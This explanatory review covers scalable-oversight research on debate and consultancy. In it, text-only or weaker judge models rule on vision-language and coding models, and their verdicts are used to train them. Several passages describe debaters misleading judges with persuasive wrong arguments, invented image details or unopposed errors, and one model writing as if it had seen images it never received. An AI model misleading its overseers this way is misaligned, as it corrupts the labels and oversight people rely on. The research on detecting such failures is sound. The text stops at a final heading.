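# Training vision-language models to reason with judgments from weaker language models

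## Vision-language models, their judges, and three senses of "weaker"

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Developers often improve such a model by finetuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. People or a stronger model can decide which answers in that set are good, but some researchers have instead used a weaker model, sometimes a text-only language model that never receives the image. The deciding model is the judge, its decision is the verdict, and the vision-language model that learns from the judge's output is the student model.

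Whether the student can learn anything useful this way depends on what the judge lacks. "Weaker" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result that holds under one may fail under another.

### From pixels to an answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), typically by cutting it into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, converting each square into a vector, and then adjusting each vector based on the others. This adjustment lets the encoder represent a patch of blue as part of an umbrella rather than part of the sky. A language model produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens based on everything that came before. The third part connects the two. *A Survey of State of the Art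 Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists two common connections: projection layers, which convert the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and cross-attention, which lets the language model draw on the image vectors while it produces text.

Most of the reasoning in a vision-language model happens in its language model. A text-only judge, sometimes called a "blind judge", can therefore reason but lacks the part that processes images. It can check arithmetic, recall some chemistry, or detect that a description contradicts itself, but it cannot directly check whether an umbrella in the image is blue.

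Vision-language models are usually tested on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of people in a boat, with a question about whether the blue umbrella is under the black one. Other questions require reading a chart, solving a geometry problem from a diagram, or knowing what a painting depicts.

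### Why training data for visual reasoning is costly

The answers to such questions are short, averaging 1.2 words in *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection. A model trained only on answers like "yes" or "42" gets no examples of how to reach them. Developers who want their models to reason would rather train on reasoning traces, which are written explanations that lead to an answer. A person who writes one needs the image, knowledge of the subject and some time.

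Collecting and annotating questions by hand is expensive. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, recruited more than 50 university students to collect questions in their own subjects. The students gathered about 13,000, and the team kept 11,550 after removing duplicates and the easiest tenth. Only 2,035 of those, under 18 percent, come with an explanation. Lu and colleagues had graduate students in science and engineering annotate the 736 new questions in their benchmark, with three people working independently on each new dataset. Both benchmarks are tests, and training sets are often far larger. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, mention a text-only finetuning set with 15 million examples and observe that most research groups cannot afford to produce such data by hand.

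The usual solution is to have a model write the examples, preferably a better model than the one being trained. That isn't an option when the model being trained is already among the best. The number of examples may also matter less than it seems. Xiao and Zhu cite a case in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples made a large language model follow instructions about as well as models that had far more finetuning. If a small set can have that much effect, errors in it matter more, and so does who selects the examples.

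Three kinds of training can use a judge's output:

- **Supervised finetuning** gives the model an input together with a target text and raises the probability that the model assigns to that text. A judge's written explanation can become the target.
- **Preference training** uses preference pairs, meaning two outputs for the same input with one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. A judge that picks between two answers produces such a pair.
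- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own outputs, attaches a number (the reward) to each, and makes high-reward outputs more likely in future. A judge's score can serve as the reward.

The boundaries blur a little in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly train a separate scoring model on preference pairs, then use its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the scoring model and trains on the pairs directly.

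### The three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Three benchmarks recur in this research, and they differ in ways that affect what a text-only judge can get right.

**MME** (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) consists of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks. Ten test perception: the presence, number, position and colour of objects, the recognition of film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, and the reading of printed text. The other four test what the paper calls cognition: commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation and the reading of computer code. Each image has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so a model that always answers yes gets half of them right. Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions and answers by hand, because models may already have been trained on publicly available annotations.

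*Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes MME among its tests. It reports the overall MME score, a points total, whereas Adhikari and Lapata report the percentage of correct answers, so readers cannot compare the two sets of figures directly. Because MME questions have yes/no answers, one of two models that disagree must be right, while both could be wrong on a question with four options.

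**MMMU** is a college-level benchmark that Yue and colleagues built with their student annotators. It covers 30 subjects in six disciplines, from art and design to engineering, and its images include charts, chemical structures and sheet music. About 94 percent of the questions are multiple-choice. Yue and colleagues also tested 90 final-year students, three per subject, on the 900 validation questions and let them consult their textbooks. The worst group of these experts scored 76.2 percent, the median 82.6 and the best 88.6. OpenAI's GPT-4V, one of the strongest models of 2023, scored about 56 percent. The team examined 150 of its mistakes and attributed 35 percent to perception, 29 percent to missing knowledge and 26 percent to faulty reasoning. A text-only judge has some chance of catching mistakes of knowledge and reasoning. It will usually miss a mistake of perception unless something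 in the written answer reveals it or another model that received the image contradicts the answer.

Language models can answer some MMMU questions without the image, a flaw that led to a revised benchmark, *MMMU-Pro* (2024). In some cases the image is irrelevant to the question. In others a person would need the image, but the model finds a pattern in the answer options and combines it with what it learned in training. A correct verdict from a text-only judge on an MMMU question is therefore weak evidence that the judge learned anything from the models that received the image. To find out whether it did, one has to compare the verdict with the answer the judge gives on its own.

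**MathVista** collects mathematics problems that involve images. Lu and colleagues drew 6,141 examples from 28 existing datasets and three new ones, which cover puzzle figures, plots of functions and illustrations from scientific papers. Slightly more than half are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a number or a list. The human baseline of 60.3 percent is not an upper limit for models, because it comes from online workers with at least a high-school diploma who had 20 minutes to answer five questions.

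Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a situation close to that of a text-only judge. Without images, it scored 29.2 percent. It reached 33.9 percent, still without images, when given captions written by Google's Bard, the text that a recognition program had found in the image, and a prompt to solve the problem by writing a Python program. Bard, with the image, scored 34.8 percent. So a model that had only read about the pictures did almost as well as the model that had described them, although neither did well. Yue and colleagues tried the same kind of help on MMMU and saw no notable improvement, probably because a general caption leaves out details needed to answer a hard question. If so, a text-only judge needs statements about the image that bear on the question, and a good overall description will often not be enough.

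The benchmarks also supply the correct answers, which Adhikari and Lapata use to measure accuracy. Their judge is not given these answers, and they take training material from its verdicts on all the contested questions, whether or not those verdicts are correct. They use the validation sets because the benchmark makers keep the test answers private, and they leave out questions that require free-form answers.

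### What "weaker" can mean

Interest in weak judges comes from a worry about human feedback, which developers currently rely on to identify a model's good outputs. If models come to outperform people at important tasks, people will misjudge some outputs, and training will reinforce the mistakes. Scalable oversight is the search for training methods that keep human judgments accurate in that situation. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one in 2018, called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a less capable human decides between them. Models that surpass people at everything don't exist yet, so researchers test such methods with stand-ins. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human with a weaker language model and the future system with a stronger one. The weaker model can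 be weaker in any of several respects.

One sense of "weaker" is that the judge has less information. It lacks the image or, in text-only research, the article that the question is about. Adhikari and Lapata choose a text-only judge "to mimic its lack of expertise for vision-intensive tasks", so the missing image stands for missing competence. Kenton and colleagues doubt that it can. They call this kind of limit artificial and argue that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap between judge and debaters should ideally be one of ability too. The limit is realistic in one respect, since a person supervising a capable system will often lack information because there is too much to read or watch. But a person who is out of their depth may be unable to follow a sound argument, which someone who has not seen the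 evidence can still do.

Another is ability. The judge is **a smaller or less capable model**. Kenton and colleagues use Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater in their main experiments and vary the judge, going down to Gemma 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and their count is a rough guide to ability, no more.)

The judge can also be **less accurate on the task**, as measured by checking its answers against the correct ones. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model, measures weakness this way. Accuracy depends on the information the judge has. A text-only judge would presumably do badly on questions about images if it had to answer alone, but it may do much better after reading arguments from models that received the image. In Adhikari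 and Lapata's experiment, the judge was stronger by this measure on the contested questions, where its verdicts after a debate were right more often than the answers of any competing model by itself.

Lacking information and lacking ability are independent of each other, and existing experiments cover all four combinations:

| Judge | Models it judges | Lacks information they have? | Less capable model? |
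|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only Qwen, 32 billion parameters (Adhikari and Lapata) | Four vision-language models of about 7 billion | Yes, the image | No |
| Gemma 7B on reading comprehension (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Yes, the article | Yes |
| Gemma 7B on mathematics (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 on MMMU (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No | No |

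Only one of the judges that Kenton and colleagues tested, Gemini Pro 1.5, accepts images, so in their one experiment with images the judge was the same model as the debaters and saw the same image. Their setup also guarantees that one of the two options is correct, because they build each question from the benchmark's correct answer and a random wrong one. Adhikari and Lapata let the models defend their own answers, so the judge may face two wrong ones.

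The top row matters most for finetuning. The judge has more than four times as many parameters as the models it judges, and it is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which means its makers trained it to imitate a larger reasoning model. It is weaker only in that it cannot see the image. If a student model with seven billion parameters improves after training on this judge's explanations, the judge may have identified the truth from arguments about an image it could not see, as scalable oversight would require. Or a larger language model may have taught a smaller one to reason, which is ordinary distillation and would not be surprising. Both could be true. Running the same experiment with a judge of seven billion parameters or fewer would help separate the two explanations.

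In the May 2025 abstract of their paper, Adhikari and Lapata credited the improvement to judgments from "weaker LLMs" (large language models) and wrote of weaker models supervising stronger ones. In the version published in November 2025, the abstract refers to "blind LLMs" and to blind models supervising sighted ones, although the judge and the debaters had not changed. "Blind" describes the experiment better, but the revision is incomplete. The introduction still presents debate as a way for weaker models to supervise expert ones, and the conclusion refers to "weaker, blind judges".

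## How a judge without the image chooses between two models that can see it

For each contested question, the text-only judge in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment receives the question, the two competing answers, a transcript of the debate, and each debater's description of the image. It has no other information about the image.

### The debate and consultancy protocols

To find questions for debate, Adhikari and Lapata first have four vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each (Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL) answer every question. They then compare the models two at a time, which makes six pairs. The questions that a pair answers differently form its disagreement set, which can be found without an answer key. One question can lead to up to six debates if all four models answer differently, so the 3,761 questions from MME, MMMU and MathVista produced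 about 8,700 debates, nearly half of them on MME. If all four models make the same mistake, however, the judge never receives the question.

Each model then defends the answer it gave. In earlier experiments, researchers assigned the sides, so a debater might have to argue for an answer it had not chosen. Adhikari and Lapata call this role-playing and want to avoid it, partly because it becomes awkward when a question has more than two options. Some role-playing remains, because they still instruct the debater to support "the answer assigned to you", and they don't specify what it should do if it changes its mind.

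In the first round, each model lists observations from the image that bear on the question, such as the position, colour and size of the objects, and builds an argument from them without seeing the other's statement. In the second round, each receives both opening statements and responds to the points of disagreement. The debate stops there because the models can only process a limited amount of text, so nobody answers the rebuttals. Each debater writes about 400 to 500 tokens over both rounds, and the judge writes around 740 tokens to explain its verdict.

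In consultancy, a single model argues for its answer over two rounds without an opponent, and the judge questions it and picks an answer at the end of each round. The judge has only that model's description of the image. Adhikari and Lapata ran consultancies on the same disagreement sets, once with each model of the pair as consultant, so both protocols use the same questions.

### How the judge scores an argument

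The judge's prompt asks it to break each side's case into premises, meaning the observations offered in support of an answer, and to give scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on four criteria:

- Relevance: does the premise count for or against the answer that the debater is defending?
- Acceptability: is it believable by common sense? A premise that conflicts with another one from the same debater must get a low score.
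- Credibility: how much detail does it give? A premise that draws on the written description of the image, and not on the image itself, should get a low score.
- Consistency: does it fit the debater's own description of the image? It may add to the description but may not contradict it.

The judge is supposed to discard every premise that scores below 3 on any of the first three criteria, check the rest against the description, and then decide which answer is more likely. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an option that neither debater defended.

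In all of these, the judge compares text with other text or with general knowledge. The credibility rule looks the weakest, because a judge without the image can only guess whether a premise came from it, and a model can describe in detail things that are not there.

The rule against self-contradiction is more useful, as one debate in Adhikari and Lapata's paper shows. The two Molmo models argue about a map that shades US states by hospital beds per million people. One debater first says that Georgia is darker than New Jersey, then in the second round says that New Jersey is "distinctly" darker, and defends the same answer both times. Its opponent makes the opposite switch. A judge that follows the rules has to mark both down on the fact that decides the question. It can tell that neither debater is reliable about the shading, but not which state is darker.

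### A sample judgment: gray cars and minivans

Adhikari and Lapata also print one judgment in full. The question is whether an image contains fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. Debater A says yes, on the grounds that there are two gray cars and one minivan. Debater B says no. It first counts two gray cars, "one is a tandem bicycle" and the other the minivan, and then adds that a tandem bicycle is not a car. The judge scores them as follows:

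| Criterion | Debater A (yes) | Debater B (no) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Acceptability | 2 | 2 |
| Credibility | 1 | 3 |
| Consistency with own description | 1 | 3 |

The consistency scores make sense because Debater A's description mentions only clouds and sky, which doesn't support its claims about cars, while Debater B's description includes the bicycle, some SUVs and a motorcycle. The judge concludes that there is one gray car and one minivan, so the answer is no.

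The judge reaches this verdict through poor reasoning. Debater A's case fails on arithmetic alone because it claims that two is less than one, but the judge copies out the claim without objecting. Debater B's premises contradict each other about whether the bicycle is a car. That should have lowered its score, but the judge instead deducts a point because the motorcycle might affect the count. It then declares that only Debater B's premises scored high in every respect, although it has just given them a 2 for acceptability. Under the rules in the prompt, the judge should have rejected every premise from both sides.

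The answer "no" follows from either debater's count, so this verdict may well be right, though Adhikari and Lapata do not report the correct answer. The judge's justification for Debater B's credibility score matters more. The judge says the premises are "based on the image, which includes the tandem bicycle", but it cannot see the image. It knows of the bicycle only because Debater B mentioned it, and it treats that mention as a fact about the picture. It ruled for the more coherent account, and it would have given the same scores if Debater B had invented the bicycle and described it consistently.

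### How often the verdicts were right

One printed example cannot show how the judge does in general. For that, Adhikari and Lapata compare its verdicts with the benchmarks' correct answers. These are the accuracies on the disagreement sets, in percent:

| | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 30.7 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 55.0 |
| Judge, with the model as consultant | 46.5 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
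| Judge, in debates with the model | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 60.5 |

The models' own scores are low because these are the questions on which they disagree. On all of MME, for example, they score between 70.1 and 82.9 percent. The values in the last row are nearly equal because each debate counts towards both participants' columns.

Most of Molmo-O's jump from 30.7 to 59.3 percent comes from pairing a weak model with better ones. A fairer baseline is a judge that picks between the two answers at random. Its accuracy would be the average of the debaters' own accuracies, about 42 percent across the four models. Consultancy averages about 53 percent and debate about 59. The rough upper limit is about 84 percent, the sum of the two debaters' accuracies. Two different answers cannot both be right, so this sum is the share of questions on which one debater was right. When one of the two answers was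 correct, the judge in debate chose it roughly 70 percent of the time.

In debates involving Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, always believing that model would score 55.0 percent, while the judge scores 60.5 percent. Using that rule would require knowing which model is best, which normally takes an answer key.

When the debaters were far apart in accuracy, the judge did worse than it would have by always choosing the more accurate model. In Adhikari and Lapata's example, Molmo-O against Qwen2.5-VL on MME, both protocols did worse than Qwen2.5-VL alone. The two models disagreed on 670 of MME's 2,374 yes/no questions. Given their accuracies on the whole benchmark (70.1 and 82.9 percent), this implies that Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 73 percent of the disagreements. A person who judged hundreds of these debates and learned the outcomes would come to trust Qwen2.5-VL more, but the judge considers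 each debate separately and has no information about either model's accuracy, so a persuasive wrong argument from the weaker model can mislead it.

Debate helped most on MMMU, where all four models were weak. This may be because the debaters' arguments exposed bad reasoning, or because the judge, a much larger language model, knew more college-level chemistry than they did. Adhikari and Lapata don't report the judge's accuracy when given only the question, or the question and the two descriptions but no debate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from arguing.

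### Win rates and the trouble with a single advocate

Accuracy measures the judge. To measure the debaters, Adhikari and Lapata compute a win rate, the share of contested questions on which the judge's answer matches the model's:

ω(i) = (number of questions in the disagreement set where the judge's answer = model i's answer) ÷ (number of questions in the set)

Ideally, a model would win exactly when it is right, so that its win rate equals its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it is right but fails to make a good enough case. Neither word implies intent, so a model that misreads a chart and argues confidently for its misreading counts as deceptive.

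In debates, win rates rose with accuracy and stayed close to the ideal line, except for LLaVA-OneVision, which won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. In consultancies, the models tended to win whether or not they were right. All of them except Qwen2.5-VL combined low accuracy with a high win rate, and Qwen2.5-VL may have avoided this simply because it was right more than half the time.

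Part of this difference arises because only one of two debaters can win. On yes/no questions, if one debater wins more often than it is right, the other must win less often than it is right. For example, if a debater is right on 30 questions out of 100 and wins 45, its opponent is right on 70 and wins 55. By the definition above, the first is deceptive and the second evasive. Adhikari and Lapata report no evasive models, but they classify models by the quadrants of a plot, where only a model with high accuracy and a low win rate counts as evasive. In consultancy, one model's win doesn't require the other's loss, so both models in a pair could win every time.

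A consultant's errors also go unopposed. The judge can ask questions, but the same model that made the mistake answers them and provides the only description of the image. If that model misreads a bar in a chart as 40 when it is at 60, its answer, argument and description can all agree on 40, and the judge has no other account to compare them with. A second model that reads the bar as 60 at least alerts the judge to a dispute. Still, the judge must have rejected a fair number of wrong answers, because with Molmo-O as consultant it was right 46.5 percent of the time, well above Molmo-O's own 30.7 percent.

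### What a judge can check from text

In the original proposal for debate, the judge saw part of the image, whereas Adhikari and Lapata's judge sees none of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Two players received the full image. One named the correct digit, the other committed to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

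The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this constraint essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. In a second, informal game, people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Often the threat of revealing a pixel was enough. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so the judge can treat his silence as agreement.

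Adhikari and Lapata's judge never sees the image. They contrast this with earlier debates about stories, where the debaters could show the judge passages from the text. Here, descriptions written by the debaters take the place of that evidence.

A text-only judge can still check whether each model's account is coherent. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob claims that it is a blade of grass. She replies that grass would continue above and below the spot. Bob now needs a second lie to protect the first, and each lie increases the risk of a contradiction that the judge can catch. The judge can also notice that an argument leaves out a step, that a count does not support the conclusion, or that a claim conflicts with well-known facts. But if both accounts are coherent, it can't establish whether an object that one model reports and the other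 denies is in the picture.

An experiment with a much stronger model suggests that the amount of visual detail in an account is a poor guide to whether it is based on the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. Accuracy fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent, but the model wrote as though it had seen them. One question asked what had created a muddy channel and what visible evidence supported the answer. GPT-6 Astra blamed a flash flood and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs, and the answer passed. The judge's credibility rule would presumably reward premises like these.

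Models that receive the image can also describe things that aren't in it, and a second model does not always object. *DREAM* (2026) describes an MME question about a church. At the standard image resolution, the debating models described pink flowers and a bumblebee, built on this description as the debate went on, and agreed on a wrong answer. At double the resolution, they recognised the building. A text-only judge could not have caught the error in the first debate by comparing descriptions, because both debaters made it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge in their limitations that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge.

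### Later systems with text-only critics

One response is to keep the text-only model but stop asking it for the final decision. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between "solvers", which receive the image, and "reflectors", which criticise the solutions and may be text-only. An "orchestrator" manages the exchange. In a revised version (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026), a solver describes the image in enough detail for a model without it to follow, then solves the problem. Each reflector checks the solution for consistency without solving the problem itself, scores it 0 (wrong), 1 (unable to confirm) or 2 (correct), and writes feedback. The orchestrator, which receives neither the image nor the problem, summarises the feedback and turns it into questions, for instance asking a solver to recount the places where a cut crosses a ribbon. The solver then re-examines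 the image, and the exchange continues for up to four rounds.

This suits a text-only model better, because it only has to suspect a mistake, and a model with the image can then check. On SMART-840, a set of 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions, GPT-4o alone scored 42.4 percent. With two text-only reflectors, Phi-4 and o1-mini, it scored 51.5 percent. In a similar run where GPT-4o criticised its own solutions with access to the image, it scored 48.2 percent. However, nearly 30 percent of the problems have no image, and Cherian and colleagues do not say how much of the gain came from those.

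Weak critics helped strong solvers much less than strong critics did. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 67.7 percent when they criticised each other's work, but only 61.7 percent when three weaker models, one of them text-only, criticised it instead. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6 percent by itself. The orchestrator, however, can be a weak model that can't see the image. Replacing GPT-4o with the far smaller Phi-4 in that role lowered scores by at most one point on the problems for the youngest children, whereas removing the orchestrator's questions lowered them by three to four.

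Cherian and colleagues also tested how well descriptions can replace images, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the problems for grades 5 and 6. The two models together scored 65.3 percent with the images and 42.6 percent without them. Captions raised the score to between 55.8 and 59.4 percent, depending on which model wrote them. Each model alone did about as well with the better captions as with the images, so replacing the images mainly hurt the debate. This is probably because feedback such as "count again" only helps a model that can see the image.

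WISE also addresses the problem of debaters who are far apart in accuracy. It combines the answers using a version of the Dawid–Skene method, which statisticians developed in 1979 to estimate how reliable annotators are when nobody knows the correct labels. For each annotator, the method estimates how often they say β when the true answer is α. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates these probabilities from it, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. WISE treats each model in each round as a separate annotator and estimates the reflectors' errors together with the solvers'. A model that often disagrees with the emerging consensus loses influence. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 77.4 percent on SMART-840, compared with 75.4 percent for a simple majority vote. Because the method estimates reliability from agreement,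 it offers little protection against errors that most of the models share.

Other systems give the judge the image. The judge in *iMAD* (2025) receives it with the transcript and checks the accuracy of each answer against it. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs its judge to read the image itself and to use the debate only as "auxiliary evidence". Such a judge can check whether the tandem bicycle exists, but it has to choose among the answers given in the debate, whereas Adhikari and Lapata's judge can reject both. These systems are designed to produce better answers, and they do not test whether a model without access to the evidence can supervise models that have it.

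Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the image in future work. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *AIM*, tried something similar among debaters that all process the image. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the debaters were right 68.9 percent of the time when they exchanged only text, and 77.6 percent when they could also send each other the relevant regions of the image. Sending the coordinates of a region without its contents lowered accuracy substantially. So text loses visual detail even between models that can see the image, and a judge that can't see it presumably loses more.

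## When arguments make a weaker judge more accurate

Arguments improve a judge's verdicts only if they contain information the judge lacked and the judge can tell which arguments are correct. Researchers have mostly studied this outside vision, on stories, code and logic puzzles, and their results vary with what the judge is shown.

### Hidden and visible evidence

Debate has helped most where the judge could not see the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate transcript. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 76 percent, and that of human judges from 60 to 88 percent.

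Debaters could quote the story to the judge, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Showing the judge only the quotations gave higher accuracy than the full debate. So on balance the arguments helped the wrong side, and the judge learned mainly from real passages of the story. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

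They also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models. A judge that can see the whole question can work out its own answer and ignore the debaters, which a judge without the story cannot do.

Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could not see the article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than without it. All the judges did better still when they read the article. When judges saw everything, as in mathematics and logic, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, did not significantly improve Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B less accurate.

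In their experiment with images, on MMMU, the judge saw the image and was the same model as the debaters, so the result belongs with the visible-evidence results and is no evidence about how judges without the image would do. The judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy when answering directly (p = 0.11; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine). The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than both, but an appendix says the difference between debate and consultancy was not clear-cut.

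In those comparisons, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to Adhikari and Lapata's set-up. On the image questions, that answer was right 71 percent of the time, and the judge was about equally accurate with and without an opposing debater. Across their tasks, though, adding an opponent led the judge to reject many more wrong answers and accept somewhat fewer right ones. That may be better for training labels even when overall accuracy stays the same.

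A judge that sees the evidence can still fail to use a good objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case.

### A proposer and a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out when a judge uses objections to a proposed solution. In their debates, one model (the proposer) writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model (the critic) decides whether it agrees, so neither has to defend a position it would not have chosen. After two rounds of statements, a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, which uses the same solution and proposer but no critic.

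The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. It is weaker only in ability, which Elasky and colleagues measure by how many problems each model solves alone. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They used hidden tests and target grids only at the end, to check which verdicts were right.

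They score the judge by **macro-F1**, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 75 percent accurate and useless. F1 is calculated separately for each kind of verdict:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a right solution the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution it accepts, and a miss is a right solution it rejects. The judge that approves everything scores 150 ÷ 175, or 0.86, for this verdict and 0 for "incorrect", where it has no hits. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, here 0.43. A "point" below means 0.01.

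| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
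| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The first Qwen figure depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. The original prompt had lowered the judge's score in consultancy by instructing it to distrust the proposer and construct its own test.

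### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The first condition compares two different models, the critic and the judge. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate still failed in two pairings because the judges were already about as good at checking as their critics. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing, it was better by 0.7 points.

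One programming problem shows what the second condition requires. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest achievable total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the examples in the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic named the correct bound, the judge rederived it and then tried a new case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

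The gpt-oss-20B judge received an equally useful objection but failed to use it. The critic warned that a short program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed the right answer. It accepted the program with 0.99 confidence, although reading a few lines of code would have shown that no such rule existed.

The two conditions fit the results of all five pairings, but five is a small sample. Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so the data can't separate their effects. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models. The checking rates come from transcripts labelled by Claude Opus, and no human checked the labels, but the fall from 82 to 31 percent is too large for a little noise to explain.

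A further experiment supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model to match the critic. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the judge's score in consultancies rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score in debates barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.84. The stronger judge found on its own most of what the critic had pointed out to the weaker one.

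In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic came within three points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's opinion as the label. The judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but none of these critics was told to mislead, so the experiment does not show how accurate the judge would be with a misleading critic.

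### Fewer false positives, mostly from one critique

Most of the improvement came from the judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. As a share of all verdicts, these false positives fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent for the Gemini pair, from 27.7 to 18.5 for Opus and from 16.0 to 8.7 for the larger Qwen pair. The judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The drop in false positives matters for training because a false positive rewards a wrong solution, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

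A proposer that argues well for its solution makes the judge more likely to accept it, whether or not the solution is correct. The critic gives the judge a reason to reject it. Simply adding more text does not have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that had its own solution, the larger Qwen pair did not improve significantly and the smaller pair got worse.

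Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges that read only the solution and this statement reached the same verdict as judges that read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. In earlier work, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did best after one or two. One independent critique is therefore probably enough for producing labels, and it takes less compute than a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful when the debaters are being trained, which none of these experiments tested.

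### People and AI models judging the same kind of debate

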